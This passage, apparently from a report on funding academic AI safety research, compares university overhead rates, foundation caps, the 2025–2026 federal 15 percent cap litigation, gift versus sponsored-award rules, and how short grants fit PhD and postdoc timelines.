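In the same study, nonprofits paid lower overhead where the federal government supplied a larger share of a field's research funding at a university. A federal share ten percentage points higher was associated with a nonprofit rate about 1.6 points lower. Company rates showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern. Graddy-Reed and colleagues suggest that universities are more willing to accept low rates when federal grants bring in enough overhead. This is a correlation, and departments with much federal funding may simply attract different foundations, but the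 explanation fits the way MIT and Harvard ration their own money.

### Whether a cap changes who applies

Award records don't identify researchers who decided not to apply, and Graddy-Reed and colleagues had no data on proposals. They cite earlier reports that some institutions have discouraged researchers from seeking grants with low overhead. At the one university of their four that supplied job titles, associate professors were less likely to receive nonprofit money than assistant or senior professors. Graddy-Reed and colleagues attribute this to foundations' preference for promising newcomers and established names, so it is not evidence that overhead deterred anyone from applying.

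There are still good reasons to expect a cap on overhead to favour professors and universities with more money to spare, whatever the funder intends. Under Harvard's rules, a professor with discretionary money can cover a shortfall that a colleague without it cannot. Differences between universities may matter more. The Congressional Research Service notes that smaller universities often lack the endowments and private support to make up for lost overhead. In the survey reported by Attain Partners, universities with the least research had the highest administrative costs.

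A low cap also attracts applicants, since a professor whose university covers the remaining overhead may prefer that funder to a federal agency. These two effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so the premise is probably false as stated, though nobody has measured how far off it is.

### Why the MacArthur Foundation pays 29 percent

NIH also lists the maximum overhead rates that several large foundations pay: 10 percent for the Gates Foundation's university grants, 12 percent for the Moore and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, and 15 percent for the Carnegie Corporation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Templeton, Packard and Rockefeller foundations.

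The MacArthur Foundation, which funds work on subjects such as climate change and criminal justice, instead pays a flat rate for overhead. Its *Indirect Cost Policy* (2020) sets the rate at 29 percent of project costs for project grants to nonprofit organisations, with a few exceptions. The foundation wants to pay a project's direct costs and a fair share of its indirect costs. It commissioned a study of tax filings from more than 130,000 US nonprofits, which found that 29 percent was the minimum overhead rate associated with good financial health.

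MacArthur's policy can pay more than 29 percent of a project's direct costs, because grantees can include a share of rent, utilities and depreciation in project costs before MacArthur adds 29 percent for administration. In the earlier example of a project with $500,000 of direct costs, 29 percent is $145,000. If the university could also assign $60,000 of space and utilities to the project, the 29 percent would apply to $560,000, and MacArthur would pay $222,400 above the original $500,000. That is close to the $236,000 the university would receive at MIT's negotiated rate, and far above the $50,000 it would receive from Coefficient Giving.

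MacArthur's reasoning applies better to a small charity than to a large university. A charity that lives on project grants will fail if none of them covers overhead such as accounting. A research university has tuition, gifts and often an endowment, so its survival doesn't depend on any single foundation grant. The study of tax filings measured average overhead across whole organisations, not how much overhead one more project adds. But if every funder pays only the overhead its own project adds, no funder pays for shared costs such as buildings.

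### The federal dispute of 2025 and 2026

That problem became urgent when the US government proposed to pay roughly what foundations pay. The government had capped overhead before, at rates from 8 to 25 percent, until Congress replaced the caps with negotiated rates in fiscal year 1966. The first Trump administration proposed a 10 percent cap at NIH in its budget request for 2018. Congress rejected it, and every annual funding law since has barred changes to NIH overhead, according to the Congressional Research Service.

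On Friday, February 7, 2025, NIH announced a uniform overhead rate of 15 percent, to take effect the following Monday for both new and existing grants to universities. About $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on grants in the 2023 financial year had gone to overhead. NIH justified the cut by pointing out that most foundations paid much less overhead than the government and that universities readily took their money. A New York Times analysis cited by Higher Ed Dive found that the change could cost some leading universities more than $100 million a year.

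Three other agencies followed with the same figure. In NSF's *Policy Notice* (2025), for example, the National Science Foundation said that a standard rate would reduce paperwork and direct more money to research. University associations, states and individual universities sued, and federal courts stopped each cap, as Purdue University's *Indirect Cost Cap*, a running record of the cases, shows:

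| Agency | Cap announced | What the courts did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | February 7, 2025 | Blocked it on February 10, and permanently on April 4 |
| Department of Energy | April 11, 2025 | Blocked it on April 16, and again on May 15 |
| National Science Foundation | May 2, 2025 | Struck it down on June 20 |
| Department of Defense | May 14, 2025 | Blocked it for new awards on June 17 |

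The judges ruled on the agencies' authority and procedure, which doesn't settle whether 15 percent is a fair rate for overhead. In the NIH case, Judge Angel Kelley found that the agency had not given the "documented justification" its regulations required, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Association of American Medical Colleges v. National Institutes of Health*. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, holding that the cap violated both the language Congress had put in the funding laws and the health department's own regulations, Law&Crime reported.

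Meanwhile, universities' national associations began work in April 2025 on a new way to pay for overhead, and in July they announced the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would use more precise budgeting and accounting to show what each project costs an institution, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), an article from FABBS, a coalition of behavioural and brain science societies. For AI safety research, more precise accounting could end the odd result that rented computing carries overhead while a large server does not.

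The Congressional Research Service points out that the FAIR model leaves open what proportion of overhead the government should cover. The White House budget office has objected that the model might increase payments to large organisations without fixing the current system's complexity or what the office calls excessive spending (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). In January 2026, Congress said that the model deserved further consideration but kept negotiated rates. Supporters then asked for language in the 2027 funding bills that would introduce the model across the government after a two-year transition.

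In spring 2026, the administration let the deadline for taking the NIH case to the Supreme Court pass and dropped its appeals in the other three cases. However, FABBS notes that the administration's 2027 budget request still included the 15 percent cap.

After the court struck down the National Science Foundation's (NSF) 15 percent cap on overhead, the agency added a clause to new university awards that would have applied the cap for an award's whole life if a later ruling allowed it. A university with a 54 percent rate therefore risked losing $390,000 on an award with $1 million of modified total direct costs. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) withdrew the cap from September 1, 2026, removed the clause from all affected awards and restored negotiated rates, because Congress had required NSF to do so.

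Under the budget office's proposed rewrite of federal grant rules, universities would keep their negotiated overhead rates, but agencies would have to prefer institutions with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal. Quinn (2026) reported in *Higher Ed Groups Bash ED Proposal to Allow More Grant Terminations* that the Education Department proposed a similar preference for its own grants. Universities that want to win more grants would then have a reason to ask for lower rates than their costs support. According to Zhang, the budget office's rule would also stop grants from covering journal subscriptions and publication costs unless an agency approved them in advance.

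The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, most of them opposed (Sweet, 2026, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*). It was still a proposal on December 7, 2026 (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*).

### How low-overhead grants depend on federal money

NIH treated universities' acceptance of foundation grants as evidence that they could manage on 15 percent overhead. The inference is weak, because universities accepted those grants while the federal government was paying a much higher rate. Graddy-Reed and colleagues had already warned that by accepting different rates from different sponsors, universities may encourage the belief that overhead is not essential.

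A hypothetical university has actual shared costs equal to 59 percent of its research base. That base includes $100 million of federal research and $5 million from foundations that pay 10 percent overhead. If federal agencies pay the full 59 percent, the university is short $2.45 million, all from the foundation grants. If they pay 15 percent, they leave another $44 million uncovered, and the shortfall rises to $46.45 million. The foundation grants cost the university the same in both cases, but in the second it must cover about nineteen times as much from the same tuition, gifts and endowment income. A professor who wants an overhead waiver for an AI safety grant is then competing with every colleague who has a federal grant.

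A university can also lose overhead without a federal cap if foundations replace the government as its sponsors. Graddy-Reed and colleagues calculate that, at the average rates in their data, a university that received $100 million from nonprofits instead of federal agencies would lose about $20 million in overhead. That money would go to professors' projects instead of the facilities that house them.

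Universities were already recovering only about 71 percent of their research overhead on average between 2010 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Attain Partners puts the unrecovered amount at $6.8 billion in the 2023 financial year, excluding administrative costs above the federal limit of 26 percent.

### Whether universities should cut their costs instead

These calculations take universities' costs as given. Critics reply that the costs are too high, and that a funder who pays whatever a university spends gives it little reason to economise. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that the present system may make universities insensitive to cost, and so lead them to overinvest in buildings and expensive kinds of research. Critics can also point to the median negotiated rate, which rose from 43 percent in the 1980s to about 56 percent in 2024.

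The rise in negotiated rates is misleading because the overhead that NIH actually paid stayed between 38 and 40 percent of universities' total direct costs over the same four decades. Overhead grew at about the same rate as spending on research itself. This is evidence against runaway administrative spending, but it doesn't show that the original level was efficient.

An accounting reform provides better evidence for the critics. In 1996, the government began requiring universities to separate direct from indirect costs consistently, and it limited what they could claim. Accounting researcher Anthony Le and his coauthors found that research costs then fell, with no observable change in the number of publications or patents, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further*. This suggests that at least some of the earlier spending had done little for research.

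The reason for the savings is less helpful to supporters of a cap. Le attributes them mainly to better information, which let NIH screen out applicants who were more likely to spend money on things other than research. A flat 10 percent doesn't give a funder that information, because frugal and wasteful universities receive the same amount. The negotiated rate isn't a good substitute either, because it also varies with local building costs and the kind of research a university does.

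Universities add that the government causes part of the expense. The Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research universities, counted 270 new or substantially changed federal research regulations between 1991, when the limit on administrative costs took effect, and the end of 2024. A foundation grant often requires less compliance work than a federal one, which is a fair reason for a foundation to pay a lower rate. But a 10 percent cap on a few safety grants affects too little of any university's income to make it reorganise its administration.

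## Gifts and sponsored grants

A university that insists on high overhead for sponsored awards may charge much less, or nothing, on a gift. Funders and professors therefore have a reason to prefer gifts, and universities have written rules to stop them from calling an award a gift just to save money.

### The tests universities apply

The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) classifies money as a sponsored award if it comes from the US federal government, if the work involves testing the funder's proprietary materials or software, or if the funder receives rights to the results or directs how the university releases them. An AI company that paid a professor to test its unreleased model would therefore be making a sponsored award, even if it set no other conditions.

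Well-meaning AI safety funders can trigger the last of these features by requiring a lab to release its results as open source. The university counts that requirement as control over its intellectual property, so money given on the condition that a lab publish its code is a sponsored award. The lab can still choose to publish its code without such a requirement.

If none of these features is present, University of California staff weigh a longer list of signs and usually go with the majority. Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011), last revised in 2023, draws similar distinctions:

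| Feature | Typical gift | Typical sponsored award |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A general area, with the details left to the professor | A specific research plan |
| Deliverables | None | A defined product or set of activities |
| Reporting | A general account of progress and spending | Detailed technical results and itemised spending |
| Rights to results | The university keeps them | The funder may receive some |
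| Unspent money | The university keeps it | It usually goes back to the funder |
| End date | Usually none | Fixed |

Reporting causes the most confusion, because donors now often expect to hear what their money achieved. Both universities allow progress reports on a gift, but the University of California treats detailed technical reports, or later payments that depend on progress, as signs of a sponsored grant.

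Some universities are stricter. Under the *Procedures for Gift Research Agreements & Indirect Costs of Research* of the University of Guelph in Canada, an agreement goes to the research office if it has any of several listed features, including a fixed period, a line-item budget and a funder's right to review papers before publication. Columbia University's *Distinguishing Gifts from Sponsored Projects* (2008, updated 2021) says that line-item budgets and deadlines may be only administrative requirements. Columbia still processes agreements with them as sponsored projects because they may indicate that the funder wants control.

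A funder's name for a payment does not determine whether it is a gift or a sponsored grant. Private foundations call almost every payment a grant, including many that the University of California records as gifts. Companies sometimes describe a payment as a gift and then ask for deliverables.

Harvard, Columbia and the University of California also agree that overhead must play no part in deciding whether money is a gift or a sponsored award. Staff classify the money first and then apply whatever charge follows, and University of California employees may not mislabel an award to avoid overhead. The University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation* differs by automatically classifying money that includes overhead as a sponsored award. A funder's refusal to pay overhead doesn't make its money a gift, however.

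### What universities charge on gifts

University foundations are nonprofits that raise money for a university. About half of those surveyed by CASE (2022), an association for university fundraisers, charged no gift fee. Another 46 percent charged a fee on gifts meant for spending rather than for an endowment, most often 5 percent and never more than 6.5 percent. The University at Buffalo's foundation, for instance, deducts a 5 percent *Philanthropic Fee* when the money arrives.

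Fees on research gifts can be higher than those figures. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), last revised in 2021, sets a fee of 5 percent for ordinary gifts but 10.5 percent for gifts to a professor's research. Of the 10.5 points, 7.5 go to the unit that administers the money, 2 pay for central research administration, and 1 goes into funds for future research. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) takes 10 percent, through a 4 percent gift fee and a 6 percent assessment on revenue.

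Other universities charge gifts as the professor spends them. Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment* sets a rate of 20 percent, with exceptions for capital projects and financial aid that reduces tuition. Guelph charges 25 percent on research gifts of $5,000 or more, but it exempts faculty salaries and will consider a lower rate if a nonprofit funder has documented one.

At Harvard, the charge depends on how the professor spends the money. Harvard FAS and the engineering school take at least 15 percent of spending from a gift but exempt direct student support. The engineering school's list of charges, *Assessments*, includes graduate research assistants in that exemption. A PhD student's pay is therefore exempt when it comes from a gift, but it is included in calculating the 15 percent minimum on a foundation's sponsored award.

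Suppose a funder gives $550,000, the amount that would cover $500,000 of direct costs plus 10 percent overhead on a sponsored award:

| How the university handles the $550,000 | University's charge | Left for research | Charge as a share of research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored award at 10 percent | $50,000 | $500,000 | 10.0 percent |
| Gift to University at Buffalo | $27,500 | $522,500 | 5.3 percent |
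| Gift to UCSF | $55,000 | $495,000 | 11.1 percent |
| Gift to UC Berkeley | $57,750 | $492,250 | 11.7 percent |
| Gift to Harvard FAS, no student support | $71,739 | $478,261 | 15.0 percent |
| Gift to Harvard FAS, $200,000 for PhD students | $45,652 | $504,348 | 9.1 percent |
| Gift to Brandeis University | $91,667 | $458,333 | 20.0 percent |

A gift can leave the professor with less money than a sponsored award would if the university accepts the funder's 10 percent limit on the sponsored award. Fees like Berkeley's look close to that limit but exceed it because they are charged on the whole gift.

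Equipment can also make a gift the more expensive choice. Harvard exempts capital equipment from its minimum on foundation awards but not from its charge on gifts. Stanford also charges gift money spent on capital equipment, according to its *Infrastructure Charges*. It applies this charge to sponsored projects only if they pay no overhead, so a grant that pays 10 percent would avoid it. A professor may therefore do better with a sponsored award for buying servers, but with a gift for supporting PhD students at Harvard.

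MIT once had an even more detailed schedule of overhead rates for gifts. *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Spitzer and colleagues, 2017), a training presentation for MIT staff, lists three rates: 59 percent on the salaries and benefits of research and administrative staff, 10 percent on graduate research assistants, travel, materials and equipment, and nothing on faculty salaries or fellowships. If a gift paid $101,920 for a postdoc employed as research staff, MIT would have charged about $60,000 in overhead, the same as on a sponsored award. If the postdoc held a fellowship instead, MIT would have charged nothing on the stipend. The 59 percent matched MIT's negotiated rate at the time, which has since risen to 62 percent, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*.

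### Coefficient Giving's gift route

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered to make grants as gifts. If a university waives overhead on gifts, the funder may be able to send the money through the university's gift office to keep the grant within the funder's 10 percent limit on overhead.

The applicant applies for an academic project, because the category depends on which institution will receive the money, and says in the proposal that they would prefer a gift. Open Philanthropy then decides whether to fund the research. Its grant logistics team works out with the university which office should take the money only after Open Philanthropy approves the project. Open Philanthropy must also complete its legal checks before it pays.

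The university decides whether money counts as a gift, even if the professor asked for a gift and the funder offered one. At Harvard, only Alumni and Development Services can accept a gift. If the offices involved cannot agree, the provost and the chief financial officer make the final decision. At Columbia, unclear cases go to the controller's office and the university's lawyers. Each University of California campus sets its own procedure, and the chancellor or a delegate makes the final decision.

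An applicant may write a budget assuming the money will be a gift, then learn after approval that the university does not classify it as one. Talking to both the gift office and the sponsored-projects office early would reduce that risk.

The application may also weaken the case for a gift. Open Philanthropy asks invited applicants for research plans, a timeline and a budget. The University of California requires its staff to consider proposals and calls for applications as well as the final agreement. A gift can include a short description of the research and a general budget, but if the agreement binds the professor to a detailed plan and itemised budget, the money looks much more like a sponsored award.

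The call mentions universities that waive overhead on gifts, but not those that charge a fee. Buffalo's 5 percent fee would be within the limit, but Berkeley's 10.5 percent would exceed it. Harvard's charge would be within the limit if at least a third of the research money went to direct student support. Otherwise, the professor would again have to cover a shortfall, or ask the dean for a waiver, which also needs approval from the university's Gift Policy Committee. Harvard FAS does not normally accept gifts whose terms prohibit its charge.

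If a donor refuses to pay Stanford's infrastructure charge, the department may ask to pay it from another account, but Stanford must turn the gift down unless the provost and the chief financial officer approve. UC Santa Barbara's *Gift Administrative Fee Policy* exempts a foundation's gift if a policy the foundation has already published prohibits the fee.

A gift is most useful where a university charges more than 10 percent overhead on sponsored awards but little on gifts. A professor has less reason to seek one if the university accepts Coefficient Giving's published overhead limit.

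### Two test cases

Suppose a funder gives $300,000 to support a named professor's research on AI safety. The professor may spend it on students, computing or travel, with no end date, and sends the funder a letter each year about the lab's work.

Harvard and the University of California would both very likely treat this as a gift. A donor may choose the professor and the general subject, and may expect a report, as long as the professor decides what research to do. Berkeley would deduct $31,500 and leave the lab $268,500.

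Small changes to the terms could turn a gift into a sponsored award. If the funder paid the money in three parts and approved the lab's projects before each payment, Harvard would probably call it a sponsored award, because the funder would keep control over the work. At the University of California, requiring the lab to release its software as open source would be enough to make the money a sponsored award.

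Suppose a funder offers a professor $550,000 for a two-year project and calls the money a gift in the award letter. The professor must deliver a set of tests for deceptive behaviour in language models after twelve months, and the second payment depends on it. Any money left after two years goes back to the funder.

This is a sponsored award under both universities' rules, despite the letter. The project has a fixed period, a deliverable and a payment that depends on progress, and the funder can recover unspent money. Columbia treats detailed milestones and a right to recover unspent money as signs of a sponsored project, and Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* lists both among its criteria.

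To make a real gift, the funder would have to pay the second half unconditionally, give up any claim to unspent money and let the professor change the project. Deleting the word "milestone" wouldn't be enough if the funder still expected the tests on time. A funder unwilling to do this could split the money, for example into a $100,000 gift for the lab's general work and a $450,000 sponsored grant for the project. Harvard allows such combinations, but each part needs its own agreement and carries its own charge.

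### What each side gives up

A funder that makes a gift gives up most of its power to correct a mistake. If the professor drops the promised line of research for another within the gift's stated purpose, the funder usually can't object. It also can't recover the money if the work goes badly, though it can decline to give again. These limits may matter little to a funder that chose the professor more than the project, but they matter more to one that needs a particular experiment finished by a particular date.

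How much overhead a university gives up by accepting a gift depends on the alternative. On the earlier $500,000 project, a sponsored award from Coefficient Giving would bring in $50,000 in overhead, compared with $236,000 at the full rate. A gift for the same amount of research would bring in about $26,000 at a university with a 5 percent fee. Since the alternative is the Coefficient Giving award, the university would lose $24,000 by accepting the gift, rather than the $210,000 it would lose compared with full overhead. At Berkeley's rate, the gift would bring in nearly $59,000, which is more than the sponsored award.

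A gift lets the researcher follow an unexpected result, hire a different person or keep the money for another year without asking the funder. But a researcher who changes jobs may lose the money. Harvard, for example, does not transfer unspent gifts to a professor's new university or return them to the donor. A postdoc or PhD student paid from the gift could lose that support if they followed the professor.

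## Grant length against the length of a PhD or postdoc

A gift usually has no end date, but a sponsored award does, and an AI safety grant often ends before the PhD students and postdocs working on it finish. Most calls for AI safety projects offer two years or less, while a PhD in a technical field takes roughly four to six years and a postdoc usually lasts two or three. A new assistant professor at a US university typically has about six years to recruit students, publish with them and win further grants before the decision on tenure, a permanent appointment.

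### The terms on offer

In its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for research expenses alone, such as cloud computing or access to commercial AI models, or for the salaries and expenses of a single project. Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for new academic labs and support for research organisations outside universities. It expected single projects to last six months to two years and gave no typical length for the other kinds of grant.

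Other programmes have similar terms:

| Programme | Length of a project | Longest term as a share of a five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | 6 months to 2 years | 40 percent |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 grants | Up to 2 years | 40 percent |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 early-career track | Up to 12 months | 20 percent |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 joint call | 1 to 2 years | 40 percent |
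| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 trustworthy AI call | 1 to 3 years | 60 percent |
| UK Alignment Project, projects the AI Security Institute funds directly | 4 to 6 months | 10 percent |
| UK Alignment Project, projects in general | 6 to 24 months | 40 percent |

In a call with a February 2026 deadline, Coefficient Giving, under its new name, again expected typical projects to last from six months to two years.

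A standard National Science Foundation research grant usually lasts about three years, and the agency's CAREER award for junior faculty lasts five. An ordinary federal grant therefore also ends before a PhD does, but three years is enough for a whole postdoc. The agency has traditionally repeated many of its programmes each year, so a professor could plan on applying again.

Schmidt Sciences will also fund a three-year project, but its money is less certain. It pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and each new payment depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal. One applicant asked whether this meant a lab could offer PhD students and postdocs only one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences replied that it could pay several years' money at the start for specific postdocs or other critical scientific posts if the university can show that it needs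 the money in advance, and gave a requirement under French law as an example. At a university with no such requirement, the professor has to decide whether to promise a postdoc three years of employment after receiving only one year's money.

### Hiring a postdoc on a short grant

The Alignment Project is a fund that the UK AI Security Institute leads for a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The institute published the fund's timetable and its own answers to applicants, so one can calculate how much of a grant's length is taken up by recruitment.

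Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and applicants would receive decisions between 5 and 19 November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Successful applicants had two weeks to sign the funding agreement, and the institute wanted projects to begin within two weeks of signing. A university that received the agreement with a decision on 19 November and used all the time allowed would sign on 3 December and start the project on 17 December.

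To hire a postdoc, a professor has to advertise, hold interviews and wait for the chosen person to leave another job, and perhaps to get a visa. If this takes four months, which is an assumption rather than a measured average, the time left for research depends on when the search begins:

| Search begins | Postdoc arrives | Left of a 6-month grant | Left of an 18-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the project starts, 17 December | 17 April 2026 | 2 months (33 percent) | 14 months (78 percent) |
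| When the university signs, 3 December | 3 April 2026 | 2.5 months (42 percent) | 14.5 months (81 percent) |
| On the day of the decision, 19 November | 19 March 2026 | 3 months (50 percent) | 15 months (83 percent) |
| On the day of the application, 15 October | 15 February 2026 | 4 months (67 percent) | 16 months (89 percent) |

An 18-month grant still leaves a reasonable amount of time after the delay, but a six-month grant leaves only two or three months, and few good candidates will move for a job that short. If the search began with the project, it would use up all of a four-month grant, the shortest that the institute recommends for projects it funds directly.

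A professor can start recruiting before a grant is awarded, but risks having no money for the post. The UK AI Security Institute invited 101 full applications and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. On those figures, a professor who advertised a post on the day of the application had about a 40 percent chance of not getting the grant to fill it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records applicants' concerns about the time needed to hire. One pointed out that starting within two weeks left no time to recruit, so any delay would reduce the time left for the project. Another asked whether to budget for the professor's own time or for a postdoc who would take time to find. The institute replied that it had no preference, that applicants should build recruitment into their timelines, and that it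 would not reject a strong proposal solely because the team still had to hire. It preferred a quick start but would consider a start in March 2026, or a delay for new faculty who were still hiring, if applicants asked for it in the application.

A March start nearly solves the problem, because a professor who began recruiting on 19 November and started the project on 19 March would lose none of the grant. But the professor has to foresee the delay, because the institute requires the work to finish within the period in the agreement. Schmidt Sciences similarly tells applicants to propose work they can finish on schedule. It considers no-cost extensions (more time but no more money) case by case.

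Even 14 months is a short job for a postdoc who wants an academic career. Applications for US faculty posts are commonly due in November or December. A postdoc who started in April 2026 and wanted a post for autumn 2027 would have to apply after about eight months, with little from the project to show. If the lead applicant gets a job at another university, the Alignment Project's agreement ends.

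### Promising a student five years

New PhD students are harder to fit into a short grant because universities usually admit them once a year. In the United States, students typically apply around December, accept an offer by 15 April and start in late August or September. On the Alignment Project's timetable, a student from the next admissions round would arrive more than eight months after the project started. By then, a six-month grant would be over, an 18-month grant would have about nine months left, and a 24-month grant would have about 15 months left, a quarter of the length of a five-year PhD.

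One applicant asked the institute to fund a PhD scholarship that would outlast the project. The institute answered that it would pay students for work on the project while it lasted, but did not intend to cover a full four-year PhD.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call closed on 15 April, as American students were making their final choices. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks, recommended sending a full proposal within six weeks of an invitation, and hoped to decide about two months after that. If each stage took the full time, a professor who applied on the last day would have heard around 10 August, too late to recruit a student for that autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation expected to make its 2025 decisions by May and required projects to begin within a year of the application deadline. A student admitted the following year would have arrived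 at least four months into the project.

The timing of a grant matters less than who funds the student after it ends. In July 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years for two Princeton graduate students to explore moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support*. That is roughly $62,500 per student per year, though the money also covered teaching and course development. At that rate, a five-year PhD costs $312,500. A two-year grant covers $125,000, and the professor has to find the other $187,500 later.

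A professor needs three two-year grants in a row to fund a student for five years. If each of the two renewals had an independent 70 percent chance, the student would have a 49 percent chance of unbroken funding. Even at 90 percent, nearly one student in five would face a gap. A lab with only a two-year grant therefore can't honestly promise a student five years of funding.

Princeton and many of its peers guarantee five years of funding to PhD candidates in the humanities, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *New Funding for Ph.D.s*. A computer science department with a similar guarantee could give a student a paid teaching job when a grant ends, but the student would lose research time. Cole Crittenden, deputy dean of Princeton's graduate school, said that sixth-year students who have to teach or look for outside money take longer to finish.

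Short grants work much better for students who have already started. A third-year student can complete a thesis on two years of funding, and the two at Princeton already had a supervisor and research experience when they considered changing subject. Open Philanthropy also let graduate students apply to the 2025 call themselves, for instance to pay for computing. Short grants therefore favour professors with an established group over those trying to build one. The Alignment Project's cost rules also tend to favour established groups, since they exclude spending on training on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need.

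### Longer funding for centres and fellows

Funders have sometimes made grants long enough to build a research group. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) argued that long-term support would help Russell recruit, and understood that he would not announce the centre without substantial new money.

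The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, while Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. He also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, and it now lists the renewal at $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate. That term would end in 2026, so the centre's second long grant is at or near its end.

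Fellowships for PhD students avoid the problem of renewal by paying for most or all of a degree. The Open Phil AI Fellowship offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal after that. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students with other funding could also apply.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five classes, from 2018 to 2022, with awards totaling about $8.7 million. In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose four students from 397 applicants and awarded them an average of $250,000 each. The eleven students in the last class were to receive a total of about $1.84 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022). Their average was lower than in 2021, partly because the Future of Life Institute paid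 half the cost for five of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* have offered nearly the same package. They cover tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and provide a $10,000 research fund and an annual stipend of $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada, or $200,000 over five years. Fellows agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing the fellowship. The last application deadline was in November 2025. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and it has given no date for reopening.

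The Cooperative AI Foundation also has a PhD fellowship, but it renews the funding each year, for at most three years, and only if the student keeps working on cooperative AI, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. Schmidt Sciences runs AI2050, a fellowship programme for established and early-career researchers. In 2022, Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million to the programme over five years.

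In 2026, individuals could still apply for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which covers graduate study, postdocs and one-year sabbaticals for professors who want to explore AI safety. Coefficient Giving takes applications all year and aims to review them within six weeks. It may turn down people who have equivalent support, but it will consider those whose existing funding limits their research or requires them to teach. A student whose lab grant has run out could have a good case. However, Coefficient Giving doesn't promise any applicant funding for a full PhD, and it may reduce or shorten a grant if the student later finds other income.

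The start-up packages in the 2025 call addressed the tenure clock most directly. A new professor's first students take most of the six years before the tenure decision to finish, so it helps the professor to have money before admitting them. Open Philanthropy offered the packages to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job, including those also considering industry. It didn't set a separate amount or duration for them, and the call is now closed.

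The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reported a smaller, earlier grant of up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at David Krueger's new AI safety lab. At the Princeton price, $200,000 would pay for about three years of one student's work, with little left for computing.

### Why funders keep grants short

AI changes quickly, and funders want to be able to adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives adaptability to rapidly evolving technology as an aim of its programmes. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2025 that its research priorities would probably change over time, and it thought AI systems might be able to do most knowledge workers' tasks within a few years. A funder with that view may prefer to pay somebody who can produce results in 2027 rather than a PhD student who began in autumn 2026 and will finish around 2031.

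This is a good reason not to fix a research plan for five years, but a weaker reason not to support a person for that long. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable, so they could change direction as AI systems changed. Funders also don't have to wait for students to graduate to see results. Three members of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 class co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements. The institute chose which papers to list, so this example may not be typical, but it shows that students can contribute within a year or so of winning a fellowship.

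Short grants also let a funder try more people before committing much to any of them. Open Philanthropy described the 2025 call as partly an experiment to measure demand for safety funding. At $62,500 a year, $40 million would support 320 students for two years or 128 students for five. The funder would learn more about who does good work from the larger group, though some of that knowledge is wasted if the best students then leave for lack of money.

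A funder can also learn from a long grant. When Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre in 2016, it recorded a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers. It could check that forecast without making the next three years of salaries depend on the result. Schmidt Sciences prefers to review progress before each annual payment, and says this has worked well for both sides in most cases. Its applicants have asked about one-year contracts, which suggests that the arrangement is less comfortable for the people who have to hire.

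Uncertain budgets are a stronger reason for short grants. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. A funder whose plans can change that fast has reason to avoid promising five years of funding. But a two-year grant only passes the uncertainty on to a professor and a student, who have far less money to cover a shortfall.

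A funder could take back some of that risk for less than a five-year grant costs by promising to pay for a student's last three years only if the professor could not find other money. If half the professors found it, the promise would cost an average of $93,750 per student instead of $187,500, although the funder would have to keep the full amount in reserve until it knew whether each professor had succeeded. Schmidt Sciences already does something similar when it pays several years of a postdoc's salary at the start, which secures that person's funding while the rest of the project remains subject to annual review.

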